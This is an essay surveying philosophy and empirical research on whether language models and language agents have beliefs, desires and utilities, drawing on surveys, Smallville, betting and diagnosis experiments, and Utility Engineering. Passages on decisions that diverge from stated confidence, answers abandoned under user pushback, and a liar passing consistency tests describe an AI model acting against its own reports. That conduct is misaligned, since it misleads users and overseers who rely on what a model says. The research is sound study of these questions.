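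Most owners who say that their dog wants to go out mean it literally, and they would find it odd to be told otherwise. But unlike chatbots, dogs have lived with people for thousands of years and have bodies, needs and an ancestry much like ours. If attributing beliefs and preferences to chatbots became as settled as attributing them to dogs, anyone who accepted the practice could no longer object when a scientist made similar attributions, though the attributions could still be false.

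### What people say about chatbots now

The practice of attributing mental states to artificial agents isn't settled yet. For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults in July and August 2024 to rate ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. The average rating was 59 for states related to intelligence, such as knowing, planning and deciding, and 12 for states related to experience, such as fear and hope.

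In the same survey, 57 per cent of respondents gave ChatGPT some possibility of being conscious, which meant choosing any number above 1. The median rating was only 6, so the result does not show that most respondents thought ChatGPT was conscious.

The survey didn't ask about beliefs or desires. Someone who thinks ChatGPT knows that Germany has more people than Colombia should also think it believes this, at least on the usual view that knowing something involves believing it. But people also say that a phone knows where it is. The ratings weren't just idle talk, because participants who gave higher ratings for intelligence were more willing to change their answers in a quiz when ChatGPT supposedly disagreed with them. (The advice really came from people who had taken the quiz earlier.)

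The polling company Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports how 353 American adults answered a more direct question in September 2025. Thirty-seven per cent said their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions, 47 per cent said it probably or definitely didn't, and 16 per cent weren't sure. The margin of error was 6.8 points, so we can't be confident that more American adults would say no than yes. But nobody would expect answers this divided in a survey about whether other people have intentions.

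People's answers also depend on how the technology is described to them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports this effect in a study of 40 mental capacities, and warns that people find it hard to say accurately what they believe about the nature of AI. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, a systematic review found that users regularly ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they admit don't have them. This is the most awkward finding for extending Hausman's argument, because he started from attributions that people accept as true, while many users seem to talk about chatbots as they talk about a car that doesn't want to start.

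Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues come closest to making the commonsense case for machines in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025). They treat people's readiness to attribute mental states to language models as evidence about what our mental words mean. A theory on which all these attributions are false needs to explain why so many people are wrong. Botanists could tell people that kelp isn't a plant, but a theory that excluded most of what people call plants would hardly be a theory of plants. Grzankowski and his colleagues accept that scientific findings could overturn the everyday attributions.

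The surveys weaken this evidence. They show that opinion is divided, and if many users say that chatbots have beliefs but take it back when asked, a theory that denies beliefs to chatbots is consistent with what those users think, even though it conflicts with how they talk.

### An agent that planned a party

Another approach is to ignore popular opinion and ask what philosophers' theories of belief imply. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) do this for language agents, which are programs that give a language model a memory, goals and a way to act. They think nearly all the theories they consider allow such agents to have beliefs and desires.

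The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a file of English sentences, which begins with a description of the resident's job, relationships and goals. The program adds what the resident observes. When the resident has to act, the program picks out the important and relevant entries and gives them to a language model, which writes a plan. The plan goes into the file too, and the model can revise it during the day. One resident's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into her plans.

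Some dispositionalists hold that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner meets this condition. Interpretationists can attribute to it the goal of holding a party because that goal explains a day of conversations that would otherwise have little in common. Representationalists require inner representations that cause behaviour, which seems a harder condition to meet, but the file contains sentences about the party that affect what the planner does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agents have a language of thought, as Fodor believed people do, and that it is English.

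A few theories imply a different answer. According to one, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, so an agent that feels nothing doesn't want anything. On Schwitzgebel's view, an agent without feelings is at best an in-between case. Psychofunctionalists let scientists who study human minds determine what role a belief plays, and those scientists may find that nothing in Smallville plays it.

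The sentences in the file also can't account for everything the planner seems to believe. Suppose she decorates the café with paper hearts. Her file need not include the fact that hearts go with Valentine's Day, because the language model supplies it. A dispositionalist can still say that she believes it. A representationalist would have to find something inside the model that represents it, which is much harder than reading a file.

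Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini face another difficulty when they try to avoid attributing beliefs too widely. A puppet can behave as if it wanted a party, and so can a character in a novel. They suggest that something has no beliefs of its own if the explanation of everything it does runs through somebody else's thoughts about what it does. A puppet waves because the puppeteer wants it to wave. They say the same about companies: Microsoft can sue Google only if a lawyer files the papers, and he does so with Microsoft's lawsuit in mind. (This condition would also rule out Guala's hiring committee, since its members know that they are voting on the committee's choice.)

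But the program in Smallville in effect gives the language model a description of a character, such as the party planner, and prompts it for what she would do next. This is much like what a novelist does. If the model has beliefs about what the party planner would do, she looks like its puppet, so she can have beliefs of her own only if the model has none about what she would do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini may not mind, since they doubt that a language model by itself has stable enough desires to count as an agent. Anyone who wants to attribute beliefs to both the model and the character will need a different way to exclude puppets.

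### Whether a chatbot only plays a part

The comparison with a novelist is close to the view of the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, he considers a user who asks a model who first walked on the Moon and gets the response "Neil Armstrong". He says the user has really asked which words are likely to come next, given the model's training text. He doesn't object to people saying casually that the model knows the answer, but he thinks it is easy to take such remarks too seriously.

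In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest that a chatbot plays a character. We can then describe the character as helpful, or as believing that the boy prefers chocolate, without saying that the model wants or believes anything. They illustrate the difference with a guessing game. A person who plays it honestly thinks of an object, answers questions about it, and then reveals it. A chatbot will also say it has thought of an object. But if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers, which shows that it hadn't settled on one.

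This is good evidence that the chatbot wasn't thinking of a particular object, though a newer model that can write private notes could record one before the game begins. It is weaker evidence against attributing beliefs in general, because the chatbot will almost certainly name Armstrong again if the user makes it answer the question about the Moon again.

Playing a part also affects beliefs and desires differently. An actor can play a murderer without wanting anyone dead, so the chatbot's enthusiasm for the party may be no evidence of what it wants. But someone who plays the part of a chess champion and beats every opponent must know how to play chess. Similarly, whatever part the chatbot is playing, it has to get information about the boy's tastes from somewhere and use it.

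Other critics argue from language models' mistakes. Grzankowski and colleagues compare these critics to a tutor who suspects a student of memorising her questions because he does well on her arithmetic tests and badly on everyone else's. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon due to operate on his injured son says, "That boy is my son." Language models reliably explained that the surgeon was the boy's mother. Some gave the same answer when the riddle was changed to say that the mother had died, or that the surgeon was a man.

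Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although Noah built the ark. Nobody concludes that they can't reason. Some of the models' mistakes also have a simple explanation. Models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks of several letters, so the mistake resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. These replies show that an isolated mistake proves little. They would be less convincing if a model went wrong whenever someone reworded a question, because then we would have no reason to credit it with more than memorised answers.

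Critics also appeal to how language models are trained. Developers train them to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text, so critics conclude that we don't need beliefs to explain what the models produce. According to Grzankowski and his colleagues, this argument works only if the two explanations compete and the prediction explanation is better. Often they don't compete, since the best way to predict what comes after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" may be to reason it out. Similarly, we can explain Franz's walk by the activity of his neurons, but few people conclude that he didn't want coffee. The prediction explanation also fits whatever a model produces, so it doesn't help anyone guess what a particular model will get right.

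This reply leaves open whether the model has beliefs. A system could predict the word "mortal" by reasoning or because it had seen the sentence many times, and the description of its training fits both. Critics are wrong to treat that description as proof that the model has no beliefs, but anyone who claims it has them still needs evidence.

Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model can't mean anything by what it produces, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model may learn to represent what people think and want while learning to predict what they write, especially as developers also train it on people's ratings of its answers. They put the burden of proof on the critics, which seems too generous to their own side, since we can doubt that a new kind of thing has beliefs without first proving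 that it lacks them.

Their own proposal is only that language models may have states that satisfy an undemanding account of belief, such as Fodor's. They call such a state an "F-belief". Human beliefs may involve more, such as self-awareness or emotion. A critic could accept that a chatbot has F-beliefs and deny that they are beliefs, but would still concede that it has states with content that help produce what it writes. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* supports a similar view by pointing out that we often attribute beliefs and desires from lasting patterns in what people do. If a colleague buys a lottery ticket every week, we say that he wants to win, whatever is going through his mind at the time. This makes beliefs and desires easier to attribute to a machine than a sudden pang of jealousy.

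Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They argue that advanced language models understand language and have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions, though they set consciousness aside. They start from everyday observations, such as that the chatbot answered the mother's question, rather than from a theory of belief or of how the models work. If it answered her, it presumably knew something, and if it knew something, it believed it. If it did something on purpose, it had an intention. When critics say that language models lack something that belief requires, such as a body, Cappelen and Dever reply either that the models do have it or that belief doesn't require it.

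Like Moore's reply to sceptics, this argument relies on an ordinary remark being more certain than any theory that conflicts with it. The strategy works less well here because critics can dispute the remark. A departure board also answers the question of when the next train leaves, but it knows nothing. Cappelen and Dever can say that the board only displays information while the chatbot really answers, and the two do differ in obvious ways. But to show that these differences amount to knowledge, they need to say something about what knowledge requires, which is the kind of theory they hoped to avoid.

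### Expressions that a machine has learned from people

We rely on other people's expressions to know what they feel, whether we infer their feelings or know them more directly, as Krueger and Gallagher describe. A chatbot has no face, and it learned its words from people who were expressing their own thoughts and feelings.

In *What Has Feelings?* (2023), Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe the gaming problem, which is that a system can meet researchers' criteria for feelings without having any. Scientists who want to know whether crabs feel pain look for behaviour that goes with pain in people, such as tending a wound. A crab doesn't learn this behaviour from descriptions of pain, but a language model has learned from vast numbers of such descriptions, so it can produce convincing complaints whether or not it feels anything.

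A little arithmetic shows why this matters. How strongly a sign supports a conclusion depends on how much more likely the sign is if the conclusion is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(sign, if the state is present) / P(sign, if the state is absent)

Suppose a nurse thinks there is one chance in four that a patient is in pain, which makes the odds 1 to 3. If patients in pain groan 60 per cent of the time and other patients 2 per cent, a groan multiplies the odds by 30, raising them to 10 to 1. But if a chatbot would complain of pain equally often with or without pain, the multiplier is 1 and the complaint leaves the odds unchanged. Its denials are no better as evidence, since developers can train a chatbot to deny having feelings.

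Even Grzankowski and his colleagues, who resist most arguments of this kind, allow that training on human reports of experience may fully explain why models produce similar reports. People don't seem to take this into account enough. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, an emotional tone, references to a personal history and phrases such as "I might be wrong" all make people more likely to think that a chatbot has experiences.

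The same problem weakens an argument they take from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. We would never doubt that a lifelong pen-pal had a mind, so Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to change our view just because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine. But we would have trusted the letters because, until recently, only people could write like that. Learning that the pen-pal was a machine that had studied millions of other people's letters would give us a reason other than prejudice to reconsider.

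Andrews and Birch were concerned with feelings, which are easier to fake than beliefs. Without the information that he prefers chocolate, a system could easily copy the sentence "I think he prefers chocolate", but it would be less able to choose the right cake, leave vanilla off the shopping list, and notice that a recipe the mother found on her own won't suit him. A system that does all of this in a conversation unlike any it has met before is doing more than repeating other people's expressions of belief. The evidence for desires is more mixed. The chatbot's warm remarks about the party are weak evidence, but it would be stronger evidence if the chatbot kept working towards a good party when that became difficult.

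### Which thing would have the belief

When a boy prefers chocolate, the preference is clearly his, but any preference a chatbot has could belong to the model, meaning the billions of weights that developers fixed in training. It could also belong to the particular conversation, or to the persona, the helpful character with a name and a manner that the developers trained the model to present.

While the mother is planning her party, another mother may be telling the same model that her own son can't stand chocolate. Neither conversation changes the weights, so if either produces a new belief about a boy, the weights alone can't hold that belief. They are a better candidate for holding the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which shows up in almost every conversation. The computers are a poor candidate for holding either belief, because a company may run thousands of conversations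 on one machine and move a single conversation between machines.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers argues that we are talking to something closer to a single running conversation than to the model or the hardware. He uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to avoid settling whether it really has a mind. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief.

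The persona remains a serious rival. If the mother asks the chatbot to talk like a pirate who thinks the earth is flat, it will argue for a flat earth just after explaining time zones in the same conversation. It is more natural to say that the pirate believes one thing and the usual assistant another than to say that the conversation contains contradictory beliefs. Shanahan would add that the assistant is also a character. But the assistant appears in millions of conversations at once and remembers nothing from most of them. If it has beliefs about the boy, it has them only in the conversation where his mother mentioned him, or wherever the company has stored a note of what she said.

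The mother can say that the chatbot thinks her son prefers chocolate without choosing between these candidates, just as she can know his preferences without knowing what a preference is. But she needs some idea of which one is right to know what to expect. If she starts a new conversation and the chatbot has no record of the old one, it may suggest a vanilla cake, and she would be wrong to conclude that it had changed its mind.

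### Schwitzgebel's asterisk

Schwitzgebel thinks people will start saying that machines believe things, whatever philosophers decide. In Studia Semiotyczne, he notes that most experts don't think current AI systems are meaningfully conscious, but he expects this agreement to break down and not return for a long time. His own account of belief includes feelings, so it will leave the question of machine beliefs open for just as long. In the meantime, people will need to tell each other what their machines are likely to do.

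Schwitzgebel therefore introduces belief*, which is belief without any requirement of consciousness. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer when asked, rarely denies it, relies on this fact when it is relevant to something else, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and keeps doing all this unless it encounters new evidence. These conditions are vague, and he is happy with that, since the conditions for being an extravert are vague too.

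He thought the models of early 2025 met the conditions on very well-known facts but not in general. When he asked ChatGPT whether waffles were better than eggs, it gave different answers on different occasions. Another model gave iron as the element two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, and a few lines later gave cobalt, which is correct. Models have improved a great deal since then, and researchers can measure how consistent they are.

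Schwitzgebel expects the language of belief to be almost unavoidable for robots. Suppose a nursing assistant robot left a patient's pills in a drawer yesterday and somebody moved them overnight. At pill time the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved them. The natural explanation is that it thought the pills were still there. Nobody on the ward will add the caveat that this may not be belief in the full sense, and in time people may forget the caveat. "Believes" will then have changed its meaning, and asking whether the robot really believes anything will sound like a philosopher's quibble.

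Posłajko wants a higher standard for calling a machine a believer, although his view that beliefs exist but are not real might seem to favour a more generous one. He imagines a cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner that answers questions, defends its answers and steers itself towards goals set by someone else. He doubts that this would make it a true believer, because a true believer should also have its own motives and plans. He notes that even Dennett, who had long been willing to attribute beliefs to machines, ended up calling language models "counterfeit people". Posłajko also thinks we should ask whether calling robots believers would serve our social and moral aims.

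It isn't obvious whether the party planner in Smallville would meet his standard. Park and his colleagues gave her the goal of holding a party, but she worked out whom to invite and what to do there, and people don't choose all their basic wants either. The standard is also of little use to a nurse who needs to know whether the robot will find the pills. She can find out which drawer it will open by asking what it believes*.

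If Schwitzgebel's prediction comes true, attributing beliefs to machines will become settled practice, and people who accept it will no longer be able to dismiss a scientist's talk of a robot's beliefs as exotic. But they will be accepting less about the machine than the mother accepts about her aunt. When she says that her aunt thinks aeroplanes can fly, she assumes the aunt would be astonished to learn that they can't. In the new sense of "believes", she could say that the chatbot believes her son prefers chocolate and still have no idea whether anything could astonish it.

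## What behaviour can show about an AI system's beliefs and preferences

A nurse can predict which drawer her robot will open by supposing that it believes the pills are in the top one, then check whether it opens that drawer. Interpretationists hold that if enough such predictions succeed, the robot has the belief. As Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman state the view in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), a system has certain beliefs and desires if, and only if, we can predict its behaviour sufficiently well by supposing that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder quote this condition in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) and make the most thorough attempt so far to test something like it.

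The condition applies to desires too, so rival guesses about what a chatbot wants should lead to different predictions. Suppose a user wrongly tells a chatbot that its answer is mistaken. If the chatbot wants above all to please the user, it should change its answer. If it wants to get things right, it should keep its answer, at least when it is confident. So we can't test either guess without knowing how confident the chatbot is, just as we couldn't tell which pizzeria Tony preferred without knowing that he thought Vesuvio was closed.

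Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the idea that language models are like photocopiers, which pass on what people have written and create nothing new. They defend it against the objection that models produce new sentences, since a new sentence may inherit its meaning from the human writing behind it. They find it harder to reconcile the idea with a model giving a new name to a new thing. If the chatbot invents a cake for the boy's party and calls it the Moonlight Brick, nobody has used that name for that cake before. They say interpretationists can count such cases as direct evidence of beliefs, desires and intentions, because the cases are easier to explain by what the model meant to do than by the details of how it works; explaining a falling apple by intentions has no such advantage.

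However, a few striking examples can't show how well such explanations work in general. Testing that requires making many predictions and counting how many come true.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile (for example, a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or high blood pressure) and had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, it read part of a transcript from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and had to judge whether one group of participants would score higher on average than another.

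For each case, the model received 16 separate requests. In three of them, it had to estimate how likely something was (that the patient had kidney disease, say) by giving a number, a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. In another, it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In the remaining twelve, it had to make a decision and was also given a rule for making it. There were four rules, each worded in three ways that call for the same choice.

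One wording was a bet. The model wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't. If p is the probability that he has it, the bet is worth taking on average when

p × r > (1 − p) × 1, that is, when p > 1/(r + 1)

Another wording was that missing a sick patient is r times as bad as screening a healthy one, which leads to the same inequality. The last wording was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability that they are sick is at least 1/(r + 1).

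| r | Probability at which to switch to "yes" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |

A model that gives a man a 25 per cent chance of having kidney disease should refuse a bet that he has it at 2 to 1 and accept one at 4 to 1. Its choices should also fit that probability when the prompt describes costs or thresholds instead of odds.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number, z, lies behind all 16 of a model's answers to a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no request j, the formula linking it to the model's choice is

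ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = αⱼ + βⱼ × ln[z / (1 − z)]

The values of αⱼ and βⱼ depend on the request but not on the case. βⱼ is always positive, so a higher z makes "yes" more likely, and a larger βⱼ makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper. αⱼ and βⱼ together determine the value of z at which the model switches. Suppose that for the 2-to-1 bet α is 2.08 and β is 3. Then the model is equally likely to accept or refuse when z is 1/3, which is where it ought to switch. It accepts eight times in nine when z is 0.5, and once in nine when z is 0.2.

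Choices alone would not determine the scale of z, much as the walker's choices about her umbrella did not determine how likely she thought rain was. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the probabilities a model states for a given z average to z.

They estimated the α's and β's from some of the cases and made predictions about others. They worked out z from a model's three answers about likelihood, then used z to predict its 13 decisions. They also used the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

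Smolin and Wilder also tried assigning two hidden numbers to each case, and the predictions hardly improved. If a model's bets had depended on one attitude towards a patient and its screening decisions on another, the second number should have helped. In the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together, so asking one of these models for a probability is usually enough to find out what it thinks about a patient.

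Weaker models often switched at different points depending on the wording. For example, many needed a higher probability to take a bet than to follow an equivalent rule about thresholds. Smolin and Wilder still credit these models with degrees of belief, because their answers rose and fell together, but doubt that the models hold them as probabilities. The figures may make some of these models look better than they are, because Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases where they could read all 16 answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, this meant dropping 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases.

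In another experiment, two models wrote out their reasoning about a case before giving a probability. Each model produced five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, and gave five answers after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. This matters for deciding what has the belief, since the weights were the same every time. Two runs of one model can read the same transcript and suspect Jamie of being a werewolf to different degrees.

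### A calculator that would pass

Suppose an engineer connects a medical risk calculator to a panel of switches. The calculator estimates a patient's probability of kidney disease from their age, weight and medical history. The panel shows "yes" if the probability is above 1/(r + 1) and "no" otherwise, whether the user sets r as a bet, a cost or a threshold. This device would do better on Smolin and Wilder's main test than any language model, because it is designed to base all its answers on that one probability. Yet few people would say it believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist could insist it does, but then passing the test would be much less of an achievement than it sounds.

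Some of Smolin and Wilder's other results partly answer this objection. They fitted their formula to two of the three wordings and predicted choices under the third. They did the same with domains, and then with wordings and domains together. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. Someone who had seen only how one of these models weighs costs in kidney cases could therefore predict fairly well which bets it would take on a werewolf. This rules out the idea that the model had merely learned a separate habit for each kind of question.

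The engineer could match this result too, by building a calculator for each domain and connecting them all to the same panel. But he would need to know in advance which domains and wordings would come up. The language models processed ordinary English about patients, party games and surveys, and determined for themselves what was in question and how likely it was. This flexibility is a better reason for attributing beliefs to them than the accuracy of the predictions, which the calculators could exceed.

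The models' estimates may still affect little besides their answers to questions. Franz's beliefs about Starbucks affect what he does even when nobody has asked him about it. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, every request mentioned the thing the model was supposed to have a belief about and called for one answer. The evidence would be stronger if a model that thought a patient probably had kidney disease hesitated to recommend ibuprofen, which can harm damaged kidneys, when the patient had only asked about a sore knee.

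Smolin and Wilder claim only that attributing beliefs is useful for predicting what models do. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that they are evidence of belief. They want future work to go beyond single decisions.

An experiment on training shows why it matters that they compared decisions with stated probabilities. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models records of past cases from which they could work out the right probability for a new one. They then divided the cost of a bad decision into two parts:

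total loss = loss from a wrong belief + loss from not acting on the belief

Suppose a patient has a 0.4 probability of being ill, and that missing the illness counts as a loss of 2 and screening a healthy patient as a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from screening and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from not screening, so a model that doesn't screen has an expected loss 0.2 higher than if it screened. If the model states a probability of 0.25, its decision is right given its belief, and the extra loss comes from the error in that belief. If it states 0.4, its belief is right but it fails to act on it.

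When Sun and colleagues rewarded models only for good decisions, the decisions improved but the stated probabilities did not. They suggest that the models may have learned a shortcut that skips forming a belief. Such a model would make good decisions about patients without having any estimate it could report or use for something else. Good decisions by themselves are therefore weak evidence of belief.

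### When words and actions disagree

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that Wilder also worked on, sets two conditions that a stated probability must meet to explain what a model does.

The first condition is that the stated probability should include all the information about the question that affects the model's decision. Suppose a model gives a probability of 30 per cent for each of twenty patients and diagnoses heart disease in ten of them. If the disease turns out to be more common in those ten than in the other ten, the diagnoses reflected information that the stated probability left out. The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the model should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues can test both conditions without first working out the model's preferences,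 which avoids much of the difficulty of inferring beliefs and preferences from each other.

The study tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, one with more reasoning than the other, on four diagnostic tasks with 200 patients each. The models could decline to make a diagnosis. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, though mostly by small margins. For someone who already knew the model's stated probability, also knowing what the model did reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15 per cent on average for Llama, and by 5 or 6 per cent for the others. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition, six were borderline, and one (Llama judging children with fevers) violated it.

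Yamin and colleagues caution that passing shows only that the model behaves like some roughly rational agent that believes what it says. An agent that stated random probabilities and acted at random would meet the first condition, because its actions would carry no information about who was ill, and a sufficiently sophisticated liar could meet both conditions.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much larger gaps in seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first checked that the models understood betting by offering them bets on a fair coin at odds that implied a 25 or 75 per cent chance of heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly. They then obtained the models' probabilities for future events, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and asked the models to bet on those events at the market's odds.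 A model that thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance should bet on it if the market's odds imply 50 per cent. The models bet on the side favoured by their own probabilities at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their own probabilities in more than half of cases.

Treating the market's odds as new evidence does not excuse the models, because moving an estimate part of the way towards the market never changes which side to bet on. A model that started at 70 per cent might reasonably come down to 60 after learning that the market stood at 50, but it should still bet on the event.

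Pal and colleagues told the models to maximise their expected winnings in one version and to be more cautious with large stakes in another, and the models mostly bet on the same sides in both. Something stable other than the models' stated confidence was guiding the bets. An interpretationist would attribute different beliefs to a model depending on whether they considered only its bets or only its words.

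In a further test, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong. Most models were somewhat more likely to change their answers when they had been less confident, as we would expect if they wanted to get things right. But the link was only moderate, and models sometimes gave up answers they were confident in and defended ones they were unsure of. Neither a simple desire to please nor a simple desire for the truth explains this. Models also had only a moderate tendency to use a search tool more when they were less sure of an answer, even though they knew the tool was reliable.

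Smolin and Wilder probably got better results partly because their strongest models are newer. Pal and colleagues found that more capable models weren't reliably more consistent, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did worse than far smaller models. But they tested no models as capable as Smolin and Wilder's best. Smolin and Wilder's main test is also easier to pass. If a model takes 2-to-1 bets only when it thinks it has at least a 60 per cent chance of winning, it is turning down good bets by the ordinary rule, but Smolin and Wilder can still predict its choices well by giving that bet its own α.

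Other work from 2026 suggests that the problem remains. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was informative, but that they kept answering questions when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty and they would have done better to decline. The models may have been more confident than they reported, given little weight to the penalty, or not considered their uncertainty when deciding whether to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) raises another possibility, which is that a stated confidence of 90 per cent may indicate how firmly a model has settled on an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

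How much a model reasons beforehand also affects its performance. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 made no errors on their simplest problems when it reasoned first. Without reasoning, it often failed to act on the probabilities it had stated. Even when they gave it the probability and it only had to choose an action, it chose correctly just 87 to 90 per cent of the time.

### Probabilities that don't fit together

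A model's probabilities can also conflict with each other. They might, for example, break Bayes' theorem, the rule by which the forecast raised the walker's probability of rain from 0.3 to 12/19. Chen, Jörke and colleagues measured inconsistencies of this general kind in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026).

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models often broke even simpler rules when the questions came in separate conversations. For example, the probabilities of all the possible answers should add up to 1, and a claim should get the same probability however it is worded. Stronger models mostly kept to these rules within a single conversation, but without reasoning, models could not update their probabilities accurately on new evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* presents evidence that larger and more capable models update more consistently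 with the theorem, though it covers only models that developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that when a model answers the same question repeatedly, its probabilities drift at first, even without new information.

These findings don't show that models have no beliefs, since people are inconsistent too. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken woman called Linda who cared about social justice. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. We don't conclude from this that they had no beliefs about Linda. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, points out that researchers arrived at ideas such as satisficing (settling for an option that is good enough) by studying how people differ from an ideal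 reasoner. He suggests studying language models in the same way.

Following the rules of probability also seems to be different from acting on what one says. Yamin and colleagues tested models on both and found that those that did well on one didn't necessarily do well on the other. For the nurse or the doctor, it matters more that a model acts on what it says. A doctor can work with a model whose probabilities add up to 1.1 if it reliably recommends a test when it says a disease is likely.

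A person who thinks on Monday that a patient is probably ill, and on Tuesday that he probably isn't, has usually learned or forgotten something. But a model can give both answers within a minute, in two conversations that start from the same evidence. This is a reason to be cautious about saying what "the model" believes about the patient, even if each conversation is consistent.

### Ranking five hundred outcomes

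Researchers can check a model's beliefs about kidney disease against the facts about who has it. They have no such check on its preferences, so they must rely on whether its choices are consistent with one another.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. One outcome was "You receive a pet parrot", and another was that AIs gain the legal right to own property. The models had to say which they would prefer and could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers put each pair to the models in both orders and combined the answers. They then looked for utilities that would account for them, using the formula

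P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome for the model, σ is how much that utility varies from one occasion to another, and Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to a certain point. If the parrot's average utility is one unit higher than that of property rights, and σ is 1 for both, the model should choose the parrot about 76 per cent of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. Choosing at random between each pair would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes circular, but the largest models had circular preferences in less than 1 per cent of sets. When Mazeika and colleagues offered gambles, the larger models valued them at close to the average value of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires. They also tended to value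 a situation more if it was likely to lead to something they ranked highly, but not when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Part of their evidence is that the models rank outcomes consistently, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. A librarian can shelve books in a consistent alphabetical order without preferring Austen to Brontë. A model could likewise rank outcomes consistently by how favourably people tend to write about them. To show that the ranking is a preference, one has to show that it guides what the model does.

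Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a Boston museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time, which is far better than chance when there are many paintings. The models also had to answer in their own words instead of picking a letter. But they only had to name a painting, and naming a different one would have had no consequences for them.

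### When the order of the options matters

Critics often object that a model's choices in such experiments depend on the wording of the question and the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues treat order effects as noise and average them out. Suppose a model choosing between the parrot and property rights picks the parrot 90 per cent of the time when it comes first and 30 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average is 60 per cent, so they would credit the model with a mild preference for the parrot. But the model strongly favours the parrot in one order and fairly strongly favours property rights in the other, so it doesn't behave as if it had a mild preference in either.

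Averaging makes good sense if the model picks the first option only when its preference is weak, as a guest might when offered two similar biscuits, but less sense if the order reverses a choice that ought to matter. Larger models were more consistent across different versions of the same question, which suggests that the problem shrinks as models grow. Smolin and Wilder found a similar pattern for wording: describing a decision as a bet had little effect on their strongest models. But they studied decisions that depend on beliefs about facts, and a model that handles those well may still be easily swayed when asked about its preferences.

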